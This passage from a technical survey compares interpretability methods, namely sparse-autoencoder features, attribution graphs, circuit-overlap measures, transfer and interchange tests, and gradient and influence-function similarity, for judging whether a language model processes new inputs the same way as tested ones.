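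On further questions of the same kind, the best features were right about 80% of the time. A linear probe trained on the full activation reached about 90%. Heindrich and colleagues then applied both to four other datasets without retraining:

- On equations with known or unknown variables, several features and the probe did well.
- On another set of questions about passages, a few features matched the probe.
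- On questions about real and invented celebrities, a few features did fairly well and the probe did badly.
- On yes/no questions, the features did badly.

An earlier layer did have good features for the yes/no questions, for the equations and for the celebrities, but the search on the first dataset had not picked them. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original kind of question but not on the new kinds. So a user who selects features on the tested set may monitor the wrong ones on new inputs, and could not detect this from the tested set.

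Results for images are more favorable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) finds that classifiers built on SAE features are more accurate on out-of-distribution images than classifiers built on the original activations. In both cases, the researchers tested whether a new classifier could use the features, but not whether the original model's behavior carried over.

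### Overlap and transfer of behavior

No study seems to have linked the overlap between inputs to whether tested behavior transfers. *PULSE* comes closest, although it compares tasks instead of inputs. The features it used for two sentiment datasets had a Jaccard index of 0.112, and every other pair of datasets was below 0.075. Even so, what it learned on one dataset was partly useful on others. A threshold on overlap would have rejected all of these pairs, including those with some transfer.

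## Comparing circuits and attribution graphs across prompts

A circuit or an attribution graph shows how features affect one another, which a list of active features does not. Its nodes are parts of the network, and its edges are the influences between them. In Neyman's program, b sets both maxima on (3, 9, 5), whereas on (7, 2, 7) a sets one and c sets the other. A feature for "the two maxima match" is active on both inputs, but the edges leading to it differ.

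Researchers have to estimate such a graph for each prompt, and the estimate depends on what they choose as nodes and how they measure influence.

### Finding the circuit for one prompt

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Activation patching tests directly whether one of these components affects the model's answer. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as "47 + 63 =", and on a corrupted prompt with a different answer. They then repeat the clean run with one component's activation replaced by the one from the corrupted run, and record how much the probability of the correct answer changes. Testing every component this way is slow because each one needs a separate run.

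Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, much as Johnston and colleagues did on quirky models, but it uses the corrupted prompt's activation a′ instead of the average activation. Each estimate is (a′ − a)·g, where a is the clean activation and g is the gradient.

The gradient is only reliable near the clean activation. Suppose the answer's score is min(a, 1.5) and a falls from 5 to 0. The score drops by 1.5, but the gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. A version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

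(a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ gₖ, for k = 0, …, m − 1.

Here gₖ is the gradient after moving a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt's input vectors to the clean prompt's. If m = 5 and the activation changes in equal steps, its values in the example are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average gradient is 0.4 and the estimate is −2, which is too large but no longer misses the effect.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) use EAP-IG with five points and keep the highest-scoring 10% of components as the prompt's circuit. They compare EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same difference in activations by a modified gradient, computed by treating some of the model's non-linear steps as constants.

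*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds graphs from features instead of components. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates the MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. If the researchers also fix each head's attention pattern at its values on the prompt, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each edge weight is one term of that sum.

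*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) defines the nodes of an attribution graph as input tokens, active features at particular token positions, possible output tokens, and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Two prompts can therefore match in every feature and still differ in their error nodes.

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs automatically, but they are large. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that one short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B typically yields 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced reader may need two hours to interpret the graph.

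Because the replacement model fixes the attention, its graph does not explain why a head attended to one token and not another. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace exactly this with a method called ACC++. A head's score for attending from token d to token s is

x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, one direction for each token. Whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the signals by their contribution to the attention weight, then removes them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges. The procedure starts from the components that directly raise the answer's score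 and works backward.

ACC++ needs only one run of the model, with no corrupted prompt and no transcoder. It does not trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so its graphs leave out part of the computation.

### Scoring the match between two graphs

The Jaccard index works for graphs as it does for feature lists, but its value depends on what counts as a node and whether one compares nodes or edges. For Neyman's program, suppose the nodes are the inputs that set a maximum, the two maxima and the final comparison. The graphs for (3, 9, 5) and (7, 2, 7) then share three of six distinct nodes (a score of 0.5) and two of six distinct edges (0.33). If the nodes were only the program's operations, the two graphs would be identical and score 1.

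Adding one word to the front of a prompt moves every later feature by one token position, so comparing features at fixed positions might show almost no overlap even if nothing else had changed. Ignoring positions avoids this, but then a feature counts as the same node whether it is active on "Mary" or on "John". Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, criticize existing methods for assuming that a circuit does not depend on position.

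Nodes can also be matched by the signals they receive. Franco and colleagues compared an English prompt with a bilingual one, and treated two nodes as a match if they were the same head or MLP block and the cosine between their incoming signals exceeded 0.25. This threshold is lenient, because at a cosine of 0.25 only about 6% of one signal's squared length lies along the other.

Birardi and Paulo group features by role, using how each feature responds to a few related prompts. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". To test the groups, they suppressed one state's features and amplified the corresponding features of another. In the best of several combinations, this changed the answer to the other state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features. Two graphs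 can therefore have different features in corresponding roles, and a plain Jaccard index would count these as mismatches.

The Jaccard index also ignores how strong the edges are. Rank correlation accounts for strength by ranking each graph's edges by weight and correlating the ranks. If three edges have weights 5, 3 and 1 in one graph and 50, 30 and 10 in the second, the correlation is 1. If their weights in the second graph are 3, 5 and 1, it is 0.5. The user still has to decide how to treat edges that appear in only one graph. Leaving them out can hide the largest differences, while giving them a weight of zero creates many ties in the ranking.

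Graph comparison needs a baseline as much as feature overlap does. Friedman and Song edited one fact at a time in Gemma 2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compared the graphs for the same prompt before and after each edit. Across 500 such edits, 94.4% of the feature nodes in the later graphs counted as new. When they counted only activation changes larger than 99% of those on prompts about unedited facts, the share fell to 14.0%. Some of the remaining change may come from the transcoder, which they had not retrained and which imitated the edited model less well on the edited facts.

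### One task, several circuits

Franco and colleagues studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Half of their 3,000 prompts named the recipient first, as this one does, and the other half named the giver first. Each order appeared in 15 wordings. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, computed the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between every pair of circuits, and grouped the closest ones.

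The results differed between models:

- In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters according to which name came first. Wording made no clear difference.
- In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters, each corresponding to particular wordings.
- In Gemma 2 2B, neither name order nor wording explained the clusters well.

These comparisons counted two edges as the same only if they connected the same components along the same direction. Franco and colleagues also tried comparing components alone, or edges without their directions. GPT-2 Small has 156 components, 10,296 possible edges and 658,944 possible pairs of an edge and a direction. The prompt types separated least clearly when only components were compared and most clearly when edges were compared with their directions.

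One head in GPT-2 Small illustrates why. It copies the recipient's name to the output in both name orders, so a comparison of components would count it as shared. But the signals it receives at the final token in the two orders have a negative cosine similarity. When the giver comes first, four other heads mark the recipient as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark. When the recipient comes first, the mark would select the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, but the difference between the signals does not depend on the descriptions.

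The Jaccard index also counts a change of head as a difference between circuits, even if both heads do the same job. GPT-2 Small, for example, uses one head for one name order and a different head for the other, and the two receive nearly the same signal. They may do the same job, but only an intervention, such as swapping parts between the circuits, could show whether they do.

A clear boundary between clusters can reflect a minor difference between circuits. In Pythia, prompts about people "working at" a place formed a different cluster from prompts about people "commuting to" a place, but the clusters' representative circuits were highly similar. The main difference came from the extra "to" in "commuting to", which the model has to distinguish from the "to" before the recipient's name.

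Suppose someone had tested GPT-2 Small only on prompts that name the recipient first. A threshold between the two clusters would reject all the other prompts. GPT-2 Small may well use a different mechanism on those prompts, but it answered them correctly, so the rejection would be wrong as a prediction of failure. Franco and colleagues left out the prompts that the models got wrong, so their distances cannot show whether unusual circuits are associated with errors.

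They found a similar pattern across languages. On 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, the multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components in every language. Its circuits grouped first by name order, then by language within each order. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with how much their syntax differs, but there were only six pairs of languages.

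### Reuse within a task and overlap between tasks

A useful similarity measure should give high scores to prompts a model processes the same way and low scores to prompts it processes differently. Li and Subramani tested both requirements on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the recipient task, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion weights: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3 4B.

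For each task, they found the circuits of 1,000 prompts, once with whole components as the units and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Each prompt's circuit held the top 10% of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They then computed three numbers:

- *Reuse* is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
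- *Necessity* is how much more accuracy the model loses when they set the task's circuit to zero than when they do this to a random set of the same size and makeup. They express it as a share of the original accuracy.
- The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus the average loss when they remove another task's circuit.

The table gives the median reuse and the averages of the other two.

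| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent within a task, but removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. With EAP-IG, the circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while two random sets of 10% of the components would average about 0.05. In Gemma 2, the circuits for Boolean logic and the recipient task were identical, so either task would have passed a component-overlap threshold for being processed like the other.

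Part of this overlap arises because the model has few MLP blocks to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and a 10% circuit contains 24 components. EAP-IG fills the circuit almost entirely with MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from these 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the prompts are.

The shared components may also do work that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker. When two tasks' circuits were compared, even the components found in only one of them were mostly not specific to that task. Addition was the exception, since removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

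Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. Circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for the two sets of science questions, and removing a task's own circuit usually hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. But few neurons appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts. Even an ordinary new addition problem would therefore look unfamiliar if its circuit were compared with the neurons that addition problems usually share.

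Two prompts of the same task can still have much in common when reuse is low, because reuse counts only neurons that appear in at least half of the circuits. If all the other neurons appeared in just under half, two prompts would still share about half of their neurons on average. Comparing a new prompt with its nearest tested prompts might therefore work better than comparing it with the task's circuit. This fits Franco and colleagues' clustering results, in which finer units separated prompt types better.

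SAE features were about as specific as neurons but were reused far less than components. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the features' gain over neurons came from the addition task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, which makes them easier to inspect. A larger dictionary did not raise reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried it.

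On the recipient task, removing all 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that determine the name vary from prompt to prompt. Two prompts can therefore share all the features typical of the task and still differ in those that determine the output.

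Li and Subramani's main findings held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. But the tasks all have short answers, and telling different tasks apart is easier than telling apart two ways of doing the same task. If component circuits cannot separate Boolean logic from naming a recipient, they are unlikely to separate two methods of addition. Neuron circuits might, but Li and Subramani did not test this.

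### The same task looks different to two methods

For the same model and task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Switching methods therefore changed the circuit more than switching tasks did. The two methods' neuron circuits had an index of 0.16.

The two methods' component scores differ even before a cutoff is applied, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 on the same prompt. RelP circuits contained more attention heads, especially in Gemma 2, and lay in later layers. Both methods estimate the effect of patching activations, so either at least one must often be inaccurate or the ranking must be sensitive to details such as which prompt supplies the gradient.

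Graph size also varies between methods. On the recipient task in Gemma 2 2B, Franco and colleagues' previous method produced graphs averaging 688 nodes, compared with 87 for ACC++. They argue that many of the dropped nodes were spurious. Two large graphs that shared many spurious nodes would look more similar than the computations they represent.

A Jaccard index of 0.5 could therefore be low for two circuits made of components from the same task, and very high for two circuits made of neurons from different tasks. To interpret a score, the user has to fix the unit, the method and the circuit size, then measure how much circuits usually overlap among tested prompts, and between tested prompts and prompts known to need different processing.

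### A shared core of features

An attribution graph normally traces the influences on the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead traced the influences on a probe's score, and found more in common between prompts. Their graphs show why the model's activations represent a prompt as toxic, for example, regardless of what the model goes on to write. They built such graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

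For each concept, they compared the graphs of 100 prompts in Gemma 2 2B. The graphs differed in many of their features but shared a common core. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This ratio doesn't measure what share of the graphs contained a core feature. If a random feature appeared in 1% of the graphs, a core feature with six times that rate would still appear in only 6% of them.

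A shared feature also may not track the distinction that matters. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 prompts, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative ones. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the kind of text, here film reviews. A new review could therefore share this feature with the tested ones even if the model judged its sentiment in a different way.

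They also compared each prompt's probe graph with its next-token graph. For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the next-token graph changed the next token every time and barely affected the probe score. The two sets of features were less separate for truthfulness, where removing those found only in the probe graph changed the next token in 25% of cases. A model can therefore process two prompts the same way when detecting toxic language but differently when generating its reply. If the tests checked the replies, the next-token graphs are the ones to compare.

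## Swapping and transfer tests for circuits that look different

When two circuits share few edges, the model may be computing its answers in two different ways, or the circuit search may have found different parts of the same computation. Two kinds of intervention help distinguish these cases.

A *transfer test* takes the circuit found on one group of inputs and runs it on another group. Researchers keep the circuit's edges, replace the values on every other edge with those from a corrupted prompt, and count how many answers are still right. This tests whether the circuit transfers, not whether the whole model's tested behavior does. An *interchange test* patches activations between two ordinary inputs instead of between a clean prompt and a corrupted one.

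In Neyman's program, the circuit on (3, 9, 5) consists of the edges from b to the two maxima and from the maxima to the comparison. To run this circuit alone, we keep b and take a and c from another triple, say 4 and 6. On (3, 9, 5), both maxima are still 9 and the program accepts. On (7, 2, 7), the maxima become 4 and 6 and the program rejects, which reveals the second route.

An interchange test also reveals it, but only if we swap an early value. If we swap the two triples' values of a, the program still accepts the first triple but rejects the second. Swapping the result of the final comparison changes nothing, because both triples passed it.

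### Several circuits for one behavior

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 that pick the recipient's name in prompts like the one about Mary and John. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each picked the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041, which is about what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with just three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of those edges.

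Their explanation is that a large network contains so many possible subgraphs that a small one is unlikely to be the only one that works. However, a circuit that works with everything else switched off may not be the one the intact model relies on. The search also rewarded circuits for being different, so the result does not show how much circuits found by ordinary searches differ.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the same problem in networks small enough to check every candidate. Several circuits reproduced the behavior without error. Several algorithms also passed interchange tests perfectly, so a perfect interchange score does not identify a single algorithm.

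*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found similar redundancy among single neurons. The questions took two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz selected 12 neurons per question and gave them the values they take when the model is asked only the first step. This usually switched the answer, for example from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group switched the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it. This was more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "weakly" after seeing some of the results.

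### Common and rare words in a copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to a task whose rule never changes. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixes the bands in their natural proportions. They extracted three circuits per condition, each from a fresh sample of words, in each of five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, for a total of 75 circuits.

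Their search method, ACDC, tests each edge by replacing its value with the one from a corrupted prompt, here a prompt where random words replace the repeated five. It drops the edge if the output barely changes.

| Model | Jaccard index within a band | Between bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
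| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

Most of the difference between circuits has nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had a Jaccard index of only 0.385, yet circuits worked equally well on another sample from their band. Circuits from the same band did overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands. The gaps of 0.013 to 0.032 are statistically reliable in every model and could be a sign that rare words have some circuitry of their own.

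*Transfer efficiency* measures whether edges found for only one condition also help on the others. Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five conditions, added edges specific to one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the edges' own condition. A value of 1 means that the edges help as much on the other conditions, on average, as on their own, and a value near 0 means that they help only on their own. In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 on the other conditions and 0.756 on the edges' own condition, for a transfer efficiency of 0.97. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

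Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. But they also report that such edges contribute almost nothing, yet the gains equal the whole gap in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit. These claims are consistent only if the added edges include some that several conditions share. Transfer efficiency would then measure how well whole circuits transfer. This is still evidence against separate mechanisms, as is the finding that, in the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap.

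Accuracy also depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones, compared with about 83% for circuits extracted from the rarer bands. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits kept more edges. The intact model answered 96% to 97% of the rare-word prompts correctly, so someone who had tested it on common words would have been wrong to expect it to do badly on rare ones because the common-word circuit did.

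In all five models, a circuit's own band had a small but statistically significant advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Makou and colleagues think this advantage comes from the corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they set the removed edges to zero instead. But zeroing reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, which left almost no advantage to detect. When they used average values instead of zeros, the advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than before but not statistically significant. There may therefore still be a small real difference between the bands.

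### What the interchange test adds

Makou and colleagues ran the interchange test on the intact models. They copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, and counted how often the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models this happened 96% to 99% of the time, and the rate for swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. In the smallest model the rate was 47% for both kinds of swap.

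This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. The researchers made the comparison at the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and a late one in the others. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the swap resembles copying the result of the final comparison in Neyman's program. A successful swap there shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but not that it computes the answer in the same way. Swaps at the first three layers never transferred the answer.

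Makou and colleagues did find one difference in processing. When they read off the most likely next word at each layer, the prediction settled 78% to 90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. They could not explain why it settled later for rare words.

An interchange test can also mislead when the swapped values are nearly the same. Yavuz set 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B to zero while it answered questions about capitals, which cut its preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing them had almost the same effect on new questions, as if they were part of a shared mechanism for recalling capitals. But replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied. The model depended on the neurons being active, but they seemed to carry no information about which capital to name.

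### Whether the tests can detect a real difference

To check that their method would detect two mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorized table. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads after the first layer destroyed copying but left the lookup intact, and disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse.

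In those six networks, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a difference this clear. But the researchers excluded the seventh network because its lookup also used attention, and mechanisms in ordinary language models may overlap more like the ones in that network.

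The copying experiment could reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it exceeded about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. It also kept or dropped each edge for all tokens at once, so it would miss a difference if the model used the same edge at different tokens for common and rare words.

Makou and colleagues repeated the transfer test on verb agreement. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Across three frequency bands with words of equal length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and only one model showed a statistically significant own-band advantage, of 0.019. In four of the five models, circuits from the more common bands now transferred better than circuits from the rarer ones. The researchers did not repeat the interchange test on this task.

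The result of a transfer test also depends on whether it keeps only selected edges or whole components. When Makou and colleagues kept only the edges common to all conditions in the largest model, accuracy on the copying task was 0.12. It rose by 0.85 when they kept every outgoing edge of the components involved. A test that keeps whole components can therefore pass almost any circuit. Li and Subramani similarly found that the component circuits for Boolean logic and for naming a recipient were too similar to tell apart.

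In a naturally occurring case, swapping some parts between circuits preserved performance, while swapping others did not. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three models the same problems as text and as images, such as counting the bananas in a list or in a picture. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The researchers divided each circuit into the parts that process the data, the question and the final token, then swapped one part at a time. Swapping the question or final-token parts had little effect, even though the question parts overlapped by only 12%. Swapping the data parts reduced performance sharply. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) reports the same pattern for text and speech.

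The difference in processing also seems to affect behavior, since the models were less accurate on images. Feeding image activations from later layers back into earlier ones made the image activations there more like those for text, and closed about a third of the accuracy gap on average. In this case, a failed exchange helped locate the part of the computation that made the model less reliable.

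### Circuits that leave out the model's errors

Transfer tests measure how many answers are right, so two circuits can score the same while failing on different prompts. In the copying task, circuits from the same band failed on the same prompts hardly more often than expected by chance. This suggests that many of their errors came from the search rather than from the model.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's errors. GPT-2 Small gives the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts in the recipient task. The researchers took circuits from four search methods, replaced everything outside each circuit with average values, and checked how often the circuit gave the same name as the full model.

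When the model makes an error, its scores for the two names are often close, so any small change might reverse the answer. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues also paired each error with a correct answer that had almost the same gap between the two scores. The last two columns use only these pairs.

| How the circuit was found | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced | Correct answers, matched | Errors, matched |
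|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the errors. The circuits reproduced fewer because they usually gave the right answer where the model gave the wrong one. This barely lowers overall agreement because the model makes so few errors. The circuit found by hand agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts but fails to reproduce 85% of the model's errors.

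Matching narrowed the gaps on this task but did not close them. It had a larger effect on a set of hard science questions, where a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but only 46.7% of the matched correct answers. Close calls seem to explain the whole gap on those questions. On a task about documenting Python functions, one circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% compared with 65.6%). Circuits therefore do not always omit errors, but you cannot tell from a high score on correct answers whether they do.

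Including more errors in the search helped only partly. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Restoring omitted parts worked better. The researchers started with the circuit found by hand and added attention heads at 63 combinations of head and token position, chosen because they helped to reproduce errors. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Simply shifting the circuit's scores toward the wrong name reproduced 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers.

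Much of the missing computation concerned the object being given. If Courtney gives Sara a bone, GPT-2 Small may name Courtney as the recipient. The original circuit includes heads that stop the model from repeating the giver's name, but omits the heads that send them information about the bone. Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the same heads carry when the object is a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the larger circuit reproduced the model's error and the original circuit did not.

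The same problem can affect a similarity score. Because the model behaved acceptably on the tested set, a circuit that explains its behavior there may leave out the heads that respond to the bone. If a user compares new prompts only by the edges in that circuit, a prompt with a bone can look the same as one with a snack, causing a false acceptance. Recording the circuit's heads while the whole model runs might avoid this, because the omitted heads acted largely through heads that the circuit kept. Zhang and colleagues copied just the altered output of the heads that suppress the giver's name into the original circuit, and the circuit then made the same error as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

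## Measuring whether two inputs respond alike to changes in the weights

Comparisons of activations, feature lists and circuits leave the network's weights fixed. Another way to compare two inputs is to change the weights slightly and see how the network's answers change. If the network processes both inputs with the same mechanism, a change that makes one answer worse should also make the other worse; otherwise, the effects on the two answers should be independent.

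Researchers usually track the loss, the number that training lowers. For a classifier or a language model, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the target label or text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.5 gives 0.69.

### Changing one output and watching another

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, ask how much a weight change designed to alter the output for input A would also alter the output for input B. Let g_A be the gradient of the output for A, which lists how fast that output changes with each weight. The smallest weight change that raises A's output by ε changes B's output by about

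ε × (g_A · g_B)/‖g_A‖².

In a network with two weights, suppose the gradients are g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (1, 1). Raising A's output by 0.1 also raises B's by 0.1, but raising B's by 0.1 raises A's by only 0.05. To get a score that is the same in both directions, Charpiat and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the gradients, here 0.71.

In a simple network, the gradient entry for a weight is the activation entering that weight times the receiving neuron's effect on the output. The cosine between gradients therefore counts activations more heavily when they feed influential neurons, unlike a plain distance between activations. Charpiat and colleagues prove that if two inputs have identical gradients, all the activations that affect the output are identical too. But the proof assumes that the network uses each weight only once per input. Transformers, the networks behind language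 models, apply the same weights at every token, so identical gradients guarantee only that certain sums over tokens match. The theorem also does not cover gradients that are close but not identical.

### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics, where they estimate how one training example affects a fitted model. Suppose we give example i slightly more weight in training and retrain the model. The loss on example j then changes in proportion to

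IF(i, j) = −g_jᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

Here g_i and g_j are the gradients of the two losses at the trained weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A negative value means giving i more weight in the training loss lowers the loss on j, as we would expect if both rely on the same mechanisms in the network.

This formula is hard to use on neural networks. Many weight changes leave the training loss the same, so H usually has no inverse, and for a model with 2 billion weights it would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse with random sampling. They draw weights w near the trained weights w\*, with probability proportional to

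exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²),

where L is the total training loss. A larger β keeps the samples at lower loss, and a larger γ keeps them closer to w\*. The influence is then the negative covariance between the two losses across the samples:

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓ_i(w), ℓ_j(w)).

Kreer and colleagues show that if β is 1 and the loss is roughly quadratic near w\*, the leading term of this expression is the classical formula with γ added to the diagonal of H. Neural networks do not strictly meet the conditions for this derivation, but the covariance is well defined even when those conditions fail.

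The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles training with added noise. Each step moves the weights down the loss gradient on a small batch of data, pulls them back toward w\* and adds a random change. An input's *loss trace* is the record of its loss at each step.

Kreer and colleagues checked the covariances by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of the training data. The covariances predicted the resulting losses about as well as a leading approximation to the classical formula. They did worse on a small language model, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of sampling. These tests support using the covariance to predict the effects of training data, but they do not show that it detects shared mechanisms.

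### Three loss traces

The table gives made-up losses for a trusted input and two new inputs, A and B, at five sampled sets of weights.

| Weight sample | Trusted input | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Covariance with trusted input | | 0.0325 | 0.075 |
| Correlation with trusted input | | 0.92 | 0.30 |

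Input A's loss mostly rises and falls with the trusted input's loss. Input B's loss follows it only loosely, but varies so much that its covariance with the trusted input's loss is more than twice as large as A's. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses gives the correlation, which removes the effect of this greater variation. Keenan and colleagues use the correlation because they found that anomalous inputs tend to have more variable losses.

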